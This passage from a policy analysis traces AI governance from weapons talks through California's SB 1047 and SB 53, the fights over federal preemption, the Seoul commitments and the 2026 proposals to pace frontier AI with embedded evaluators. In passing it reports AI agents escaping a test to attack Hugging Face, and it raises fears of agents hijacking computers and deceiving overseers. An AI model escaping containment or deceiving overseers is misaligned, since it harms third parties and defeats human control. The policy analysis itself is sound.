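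The phrase spread widely. Crootof, in *A Meaningful Floor for Meaningful Human Control*, writes that its popularity led some people to think it was already binding law, although there was no consensus on what it required. In 2019 the countries in the talks endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, write that this principle is "exactly where the international consensus stops".

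China's position shows how little endorsing "meaningful human control" can commit a state to. Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* reports that China has consistently said autonomous weapons must stay under such control. But in 2018 China proposed a definition of these weapons that would include only systems nobody could switch off once they had started, which few armies would want. The article calls this a rhetorical commitment that leaves ample room for interpretation. The United States preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is at least as open to interpretation.

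*Meaningful Human Control* (2022), a paper for a European network of disarmament researchers, attributes the stalling of the talks to debates about terminology. But those debates may be a symptom rather than the cause, because countries that want to build autonomous weapons have a reason to keep arguing about definitions. Those countries might have blocked a precise text even faster.

*Autonomous weapons* (2026), an appeal by the International Committee of the Red Cross, urged governments to preserve meaningful human control, 13 years after Moyes coined the phrase. By the conference of November 2026, the main dispute was whether new rules should be binding. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the effort to negotiate a binding agreement. Campaigners counted 98 countries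 that supported this or were open to it. The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The convention works by consensus, so their opposition was decisive.

On 21 November the governments instead gave a group of experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to write an international "instrument". That word covers both a binding protocol and a non-binding framework, and countries will choose between them only when the drafting is finished. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

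This is a more honest kind of open wording than "meaningful human control", because every government knows what it has left undecided. It also reverses the order of events in the other cases, since the drafters will have to specify what human control requires before anybody knows whether the rules will be binding. Governments may accept stricter language if they think it will be voluntary, and then refuse to make it binding. Even if the experts produce a clear text, any of the convention's 128 member countries can block a treaty in 2028.

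## AI bills and company commitments, 2023 to 2025

Fifteen months after the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, signatories had a specific bill to support or oppose. California's SB 1047 proposed turning a general concern about disaster into duties for particular companies. In 2025, Congress fought over whether states could enforce such laws. AI companies had already made commitments in Seoul that let each company set its own risk thresholds.

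### SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director had not wanted to propose a list of interventions in 2023.

The final version covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times the common estimate for GPT-4. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

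The duty of care was among the most disputed provisions. If a company published a model for anyone to download, and a stranger stripped out the safeguards and used it to attack a power grid, a court would have to decide whether the company had been careless. An industry coalition that included the trade group CCIA (2024) said the bill imposed "untenable liability risks" on developers. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, thought the bill remarkably mild. They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks, would not need permission to release a model, and would not be strictly liable, so they would not owe damages just because a catastrophe had occurred.

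People also disagreed about whether the state should be able to act before any harm occurred, and whether a model's size was a sensible test of its danger.

The state Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May, according to LAist, but opposition grew over the summer. More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator signed a letter claiming that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech". In August an Assembly committee removed a proposed new regulator, the penalty of perjury for false statements, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The table shows the positions of some of the best-known signatories of the 2023 statement, or their companies, on the bill after those changes.

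| Signatory in 2023 | Position on the amended bill | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Strong support | The least that effective regulation requires; some catastrophic risks could emerge within years |
| Dario Amodei, for Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh costs | Companies would have to be honest about their safety plans; early enforcement could still go too far |
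| Sam Altman's company, OpenAI | Opposed | Washington should regulate frontier AI; the bill could drive engineers out of California |
| Demis Hassabis's parent company, Google | Opposed | Set out its concerns in a letter to Wiener |

Altman and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement as individuals, so the table doesn't show that either man changed his mind. But they had said that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, and their companies did not support the first major American bill meant to reduce that risk. OpenAI (2024) did support the bill's aim of ensuring that companies develop and deploy frontier systems safely.

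Commercial interest explains much of this, but not all. OpenAI and Google would have had to comply, and the three professors would not. But Anthropic and xAI would also have had to comply, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill. About 120 current and former employees of leading AI laboratories supported it, including some whose employers opposed it. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), their statement called it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Mozilla opposed the bill, although it had trained no model near the threshold. Its interest was in open-source software, whose developers can't control what other people do with a copy.

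Party politics explains very little of the opposition to the bill. Roll Call (2024) reported that the opponents included eight Democrats from California's congressional delegation, and that one of them, Zoe Lofgren, saw "very little public safety benefit" in the bill.

The August amendments allow a rough test of the third explanation, poor drafting. Anthropic had declined to support the earlier version in a letter asking for changes. After getting many of them, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that the bill was "substantially improved", though it was still unsure about the result. It thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had, until very late, paid too little attention to keeping the burdens small. Better drafting therefore seems to have won over one company, but not OpenAI, Google or the industry coalition.

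Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's complaint that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right. OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing rules about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but that objection would have applied to any state's rules on the subject, however well written.

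The coalition lost members only on the side that wanted less regulation. In the five-group model, the group that wants a complete halt may reject a modest law for fear that it will prevent a stronger one, but Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported SB 1047 even though they thought it was very modest.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". But he objected that the bill regulated models based on their cost and computation, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. The bill would cover a very large model that summarised emails, but might not cover a small one trained on the genetics of viruses.

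Exactly one year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom had objected that the vetoed bill concentrated on the largest companies and didn't distinguish between high-risk and harmless uses. SB 53 concentrates on those companies at least as much and doesn't make that distinction either, so his published objections can't be the whole reason for the veto.

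The duties had changed much more than the threshold. SB 53 has no compulsory audit, no shutdown requirement and no general duty to take reasonable care. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. Senator Wiener's office presented the bill as a way to turn commitments that companies had already made voluntarily into requirements for all of them.

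The process also changed after the veto. Newsom set up a group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier AI. One of its three leaders was the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. The group's report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, all of which appear in SB 53. Supporters of open wording predict that a coalition will hold better if its members keep working together after the first announcement. This group is one of their better examples, although the bill it advised on required much less than SB 1047.

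In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, citing lessons from the bill's predecessor. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill before it passed, but welcomed the law as "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", in a statement that Representative Doris Matsui (2025) quoted. SB 53 lets California accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own, which partly met OpenAI's earlier objection to state regulation. But it was still a state law about catastrophic risk, so its lighter burden probably mattered to OpenAI as well.

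The cautious side kept supporting the bill, and at least some companies that had resisted SB 1047 found this successor acceptable. The compromise let a company meet its legal duties without any outsider checking whether its precautions were good enough.

### The moratorium on state laws

In May 2025, while SB 53 was still in the California legislature, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Congress had no national rules ready to replace them. Technology companies wanted preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state.

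Several groups opposed the moratorium, and they had little else in common:

- **Child-safety advocates** wanted to keep state laws against sexual deepfakes and manipulative chatbots.
- **State officials** of both parties defended their right to legislate. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress, and more than 30 California legislators warned of a threat to "public safety and state sovereignty", as the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) put it.
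- **Musicians and actors** wanted to keep protections against copies of their voices and faces. Tennessee, home of the country music industry, had passed such a law in 2024.
- **AI safety organisations** feared losing bills like SB 53, which were then the best prospect of any binding American rule on frontier AI.

Only the AI safety organisations were thinking mainly about catastrophe. A songwriter in Nashville could oppose the moratorium without an opinion on superintelligence, and an attorney general could oppose it while thinking her own state's AI laws were badly written. Their shared opposition comes closer to Sunstein's agreement on measures than any of the four AI statements does, because everyone knew the Senate had to delete a specific clause.

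The opponents nearly lost some of their most useful allies just before the vote. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate. It would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics said companies would use that wording to attack the laws the compromise was supposed to protect. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day.

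On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The opposition was less united than the margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he had lost. If the compromise had used clearer exemptions, some defenders of children and artists might have accepted it, and the AI safety organisations would have lost them as allies.

Party politics can't explain a vote of 99 to 1, although distrust of Washington helped bring Republicans into the coalition. Self-interest explains the artists' position better than it explains that of the attorneys general. Drafting mattered a great deal, because ten years is a very long time in AI, the House had offered the states nothing in return, and one phrase was enough to ruin the compromise.

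### Is it easier to block than to build?

The five-group model suggests that all five groups can oppose a moratorium that loosens the rules without discussing what they would prefer instead. Every group wants stricter rules than today's, so the moratorium would move each one further from its ideal.

Blocking a proposal also leaves less work to do afterwards than passing one. The opponents of the moratorium didn't have to choose a threshold, appoint an inspector or find money for enforcement, because the existing state laws remained in force. Their agreement is tested when somebody offers them a federal law in exchange for accepting a moratorium. Each group must then weigh what it would gain against what it would lose, and the groups can reach different conclusions.

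For about a year nobody made a serious offer of that kind, and the coalition in Congress held together. In November 2025 Republican leaders looked for another bill to carry a preemption clause (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Matsui's letter was part of the resistance, and the attempt failed. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 11 December that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

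Some opponents of preemption had said all along that they would accept it if they got the right terms in return. One was Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who had signed the 2023 statement. In December 2025 he said he didn't object to preemption in principle but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025).

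### The first real offer

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and accept audits by licensed outside organisations. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

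The coalition stayed together in opposing the draft, but its members now had to give different reasons, and they wanted different repairs:

- Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk. He told the reporter for Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".
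- Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project thought the draft traded away child-safety, civil rights and consumer laws for nothing. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions called it a giveaway to the AI industry, as Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported.
- J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, said the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them.
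- Lieu and two other House Democrats wrote in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) that they did not support the draft as it stood.

Objections also came from the other direction. NetChoice, a technology trade group, feared that auditors would expose companies' trade secrets, and the conservative Texas congressman Chip Roy rejected preemption outright.

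Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI joked that the draft was a true bipartisan compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, but still worse than nothing because it would override so many state laws. It was unclear exactly which laws, since no previous preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating" and courts had no precedent to follow. Some commentators thought the draft would replace only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while others expected it to reach much further. Bullock predicted that if the sponsors clearly limited the preemption to those safety laws, most AI safety advocates and several other groups, including child-safety advocates, would support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

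Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors tested half of his prediction by introducing a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would prevent states from adding new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, protections for minors or rules for people who use AI. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, said it was very much a step in the right direction. An organisation that studies AI auditing still wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready.

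All of these comments come from *What They're Saying*, a release for which Rep. Trahan's office selected praise. It quotes nine organisations, many of which work on frontier AI policy, but no unions or artists' groups. The narrower clause had won back people whose main worry was catastrophe. It gave others less reason to move from opposition to support, because a federal audit of frontier models doesn't help flight attendants or singers.

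Preemption was also the part industry most wanted. CCIA, the trade group that had opposed SB 1047, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion by 2035, almost all of it through extra tax revenue. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI. On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed moving further from what industry wanted, with "floor preemption" that would leave in force any state law more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether this would leave companies with the same patchwork they have now. In the model's terms, each change that reassures the groups at the strict end makes the law less attractive to the company at the other end.

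So the blocking coalition has succeeded without producing a law. Eleven AI bills passed a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached a floor vote by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). At the end of November, Congress had still not passed a preemption statute, and the question was about to move to a House with a Democratic majority. Anthropic had meanwhile circulated its own bill, which would override some state laws.

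The coalition's success in stopping Congress from overriding state AI laws did not ensure that states would keep them. Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024, and both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

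### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, three months before SB 1047 passed, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and Britain. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Meta also signed, although its leaders had not signed the one-sentence statement of 2023. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would become "intolerable" unless the company reduced them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

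Although this sounds stricter than anything in SB 1047, the companies were to choose the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". The commitment was partly a concrete measure and partly a vague principle, a distinction that would matter to Stix and Maas. Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but nobody outside the company could say in advance what the framework would forbid.

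METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks at the end of 2025. Companies missing from its list included Zhipu and the French developer Mistral.

The companies' frameworks set different thresholds. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI has a similar test for novices. Meta's test, in its February 2025 framework, was whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that gives useful instructions for growing a dangerous virus, a second company's equally helpful model could cross Anthropic's threshold but stay below Meta's, because an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. In August 2025 xAI used scores on particular tests, such as answering fewer than one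 in 20 of a set of dangerous questions. Such scores are easy to check but are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could learn.

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published an assessment of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most could have improved considerably by copying other companies. Almost none had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or stated the level of capability at which they would pause development, although both were among their main promises in Seoul. The missing pause thresholds would be a gap under any criteria, though the low scores partly reflect a demanding standard and the industry's inexperience compared with nuclear power.

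Companies have also both loosened and tightened their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks, and five months later Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before releasing a new model under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer had to prevent certain sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral promise to stop training if its safeguards weren't ready. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead".

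Some revision is reasonable, because a threshold written in 2024 could easily turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic had argued in its letter on SB 1047 that methods for reducing AI risk still resembled research problems more than established practice. This uncertainty is the best defence of leaving the thresholds open, but it supports Google's addition better than it supports changes that companies explained by citing other companies.

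Each signatory could decide what the commitments required, so it is not surprising that none publicly withdrew. Disputes arose over implementation. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promises by making its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available in March without detailed safety information. Google said it was keeping its commitments and had earlier described the March version as experimental, but there was no arbiter to decide whether the commitments covered experimental releases.

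Competition is the most likely explanation for the weakened promises, since both OpenAI and Anthropic mentioned it. Politics probably explains why nobody pressed the companies harder. By the time of the Paris summit, the new American administration was warning against excessive regulation, and the French government was more interested in attracting investment. The wording of the commitments made both problems worse because it named no one who could reject an inadequate threshold.

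The commitments had one lasting effect through SB 53, which gave the large companies' frameworks legal force in California. A company that publishes a framework and then ignores it can now be fined up to $1 million. But the law lets each company choose its own thresholds. As Bullock points out, xAI complies by publishing a bare document that describes its precautions in general terms, and California has no realistic way to demand more. The federal draft of June 2026 would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for such documents.

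## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted governments to have tools for slowing AI down, but they didn't agree on when to use them. On 12 September, the head of Anthropic argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should already be slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He also defined "pacing" and divided it into steps that others could accept or reject separately.

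### From a word to a plan

Dario Amodei signed the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023, but he thinks a slowdown would have made little sense then because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of 2023 could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, OpenAI's agents had also escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could hijack computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two of research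 could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan begins with outside evaluators. Each frontier company would give them the same ongoing access as its own employees, so they could report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks similarly. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did.

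Frontier companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel even if their motive is safety.

Lastly, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes three levels of agreement that Amodei proposed. The easiest would be a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit for AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties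 that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent. The comparison makes his proposal look more practical than it is, because inspectors can count missiles, but countries have no agreed unit for the speed of AI progress.

The July signatories had meant several things by "pacing". Amodei's definition requires companies to take "adequate time" to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", so it rules out Micah Carroll's indefinite ban but could suit Dean Ball, who had in mind only a temporary slowdown. But "adequate" is as open-ended as "feasible" and "reasonable" in the American statutes that Sunstein describes, and somebody still had to replace it with a number.

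### What the endorsers accepted

Sam Altman agreed within hours to both the general aim and one specific measure. According to ABC News, he called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would admit them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said that his company didn't need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to address safety.

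VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, report only that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction of Amodei's proposal. The two men could back that direction without agreeing to let evaluators on site or delay any model. All four men shared the principle that AI should advance more slowly, but only Amodei and Altman had clearly agreed on a specific measure.

Other people who worried about AI didn't want Amodei's plan. Senator Bernie Sanders had asked the companies in August for a pause, which Amodei's essay expressly rejects. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change what companies build, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about, and was preparing to sell shares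 to the public while boasting of a $30 trillion market.

Sanders objected that the remedy was not strict enough, while Karpf asked who should have the authority to choose a remedy. A bill that put government inspectors in charge of a modest slowdown might satisfy Karpf but disappoint Sanders.

### An accord without a speed limit

Seventeen days after the essay, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after President Trump's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

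Under the accord, companies should monitor frontier models for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour, such as hacking. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

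Zuckerberg and Huang don't appear in VandeHei and Allen's account of who backed Amodei in September. The accord could include them partly because it required less than Amodei wanted. None of its four layers of control limits how fast a company may improve its models. Its outside auditors also needn't be embedded in the company, so a company could plausibly comply by paying a firm to review its safety tests once a year, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators with desks, access badges and company laptops.

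The people who welcomed the accord had different reasons. Amodei wanted outside checks because he feared losing control of AI. Zuckerberg, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Huang likewise told the meeting that safety earns trust. The signatories could support an audit without agreeing on what might go wrong, which is the kind of agreement Sunstein defends.

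They had not settled whether the accord should lead to a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as complete and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allowed both readings by stating that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Sacks's reaction gave some support to the fear of group E in the five-group model that a weak measure would block a stronger one.

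### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill was the company's version of the law its chief executive had asked for. Many safety advocates were disappointed and called it weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

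Under the draft, evaluators would not have needed a licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The word "imminent" might have made the draft useless in the case that had persuaded Amodei to write his essay. In September, he had feared a disaster 6 to 12 months away. To stop a company from building the models that could cause it, a government lawyer would have had to persuade a judge that a danger that far off was imminent. If the lawyer waited until the danger was closer, the models might already be running inside the company.

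The absence of a licence mattered because, if anybody can be an evaluator, a company can look for a lenient one. A licensing body could at least refuse firms that lacked expertise or depended on their clients.

Anthropic may have drafted a mild bill because it thought Congress would reject anything stronger. But a regulated company also benefits from a mild bill, and outsiders can't tell from the text which motive mattered more. The advocates who objected still wanted a law on frontier AI, but the word "pacing" had hidden how much they and Anthropic disagreed about what it should contain.

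### Three appeals on one day

On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each called for limits on AI, within hours of one another. Some of their proposals were much more specific than others.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also stop AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would pace progress at the frontier. According to VandeHei and Allen, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases, a power that sounds broader than the one in the October draft. Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". He still considered a general pause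 infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The effect of the wait depends on how much a new model speeds up research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would need 200 days to build its next model with the help of its old one, and 100 days with the help of its new one. If it must rely on the old model for the first 90 days, it completes 45% of the work. The new model then helps it finish the rest in 55 days, for a total of 145, so the 90-day wait delays the next model by 45 days.

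If the new model were so good that the whole job would take only 20 days, the company would again complete 45% of the work during the wait, then need 11 more days to finish. The total would be 101 days, about five times as long as without the rule. So the wait slows ordinary progress moderately and a runaway acceleration severely, which makes it a fairly good speed limit. It would work only if somebody could check that the company's researchers weren't using the new model early, which is one reason Amodei's plan starts with evaluators.

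OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a memo by Altman and Brockman, proposes a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman and Brockman fear that even a perfectly aligned system could be so far beyond human understanding that nobody could control it. They want "evolving limits", and they want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold of capability.

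The two rules could lead to opposite results. A company that proved its safeguards within a week could move on under OpenAI's principles but would still have to wait under Amodei's rule. A company that waited 90 days without learning anything about how to control its model could continue if Amodei's rule were the only one, but not under OpenAI's principles. A law could include both rules, but a person who supports one need not support the other.

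In a commentary on the memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point about the word "evolving", because a limit that moves whenever a company passes a test works more like a checkpoint. But a checkpoint can stop a company if somebody else decides whether it has passed, whereas under the Seoul commitments each company decided for itself.

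Downes also notes that OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which describes how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower number is better. Perplexity is easier to measure than "superintelligence", and a regulator could write a number into a rule. But perplexity doesn't show how a model compares with people, and a regulator couldn't tell from a fall from 10 to 9 whether the model had learned to deceive its overseers.

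Twelve days before the memo, Altman told the *New York Times* that he and Brockman both thought giving AI control would be a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) adds that the two men differ on the risks and safeguards. They could still sign a joint memo about thresholds, perhaps because it left the safeguards for later.

Hassabis made the least specific request. He endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Almost everyone in the debate could accept that principle. Hassabis said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said the same week that there was "no path forward without regulation", which also leaves open what the regulation would require.

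### What happened to each measure

This table covers the main proposals up to early December 2026. The third column names the people and groups that supported each measure or, where noted, only its general direction.

| Date | Measure | Support | Opposition or criticism | Action by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Evaluators with employee-like access | Amodei, Altman | Doubts about evaluators' independence | Anthropic admitted a team from METR in October |
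| 12 September | Common safety standards | Amodei; Altman welcomed a federal framework | Karpf objected to industry policing itself | Six companies promised regular meetings |
| 12 September | Limits on the rate of progress | Amodei, Altman; Hassabis and Musk backed the direction | Trump resisted a coordinated slowdown; Sanders wanted a pause | No shared limit |
| 12 September | International agreements | Amodei; Hassabis backed a related pact in November | Competition with China stood in the way | The White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China |
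| 29 September | Internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Six companies, Trump, Sacks | Amodei thought it only a start | Voluntary accord with no legal force |
| 16 October | Anthropic's draft federal bill | Anthropic | Safety advocates thought it too weak | Anthropic promised to rewrite one part; Congress passed no law |
| 30 November | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Amodei | Sacks attacked the whole plan | Anthropic began a 14-day trial |
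| 30 November | Government power to block training or releases | Amodei | Sacks attacked the whole plan | No law |
| 30 November | Limits on AI's abilities relative to people | Altman, Brockman | Downes thought it amounted to no limit | No shared limit |

Measures that a company could carry out alone made more progress than collective ones. Anthropic admitted evaluators less than five weeks after promising to do so, while VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after the September essay. The comparison is a little unfair, because eleven weeks is a very short time for Congress to pass a law. But companies had also failed to agree on a shared limit, which doesn't always require legislation.

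### How much the evaluators could do

Anthropic acted first, choosing an evaluator that it would pay. Six days after the essay was published, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture, a large consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

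An evaluator that depends on a company for its income has a reason to be lenient. Banks once paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and those agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Anthropic's standard, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that evaluators should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially. A billion-dollar line of business built around one client would be hard to reconcile with that standard.

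The same announcement, on 15 October, introduced the team from METR, the nonprofit that had counted the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic said that METR would publish its findings, but kept the right to remove certain sensitive information.

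METR published two assessments on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Outside evaluators ought to make this sort of disagreement public, and Anthropic allowed METR to do so.

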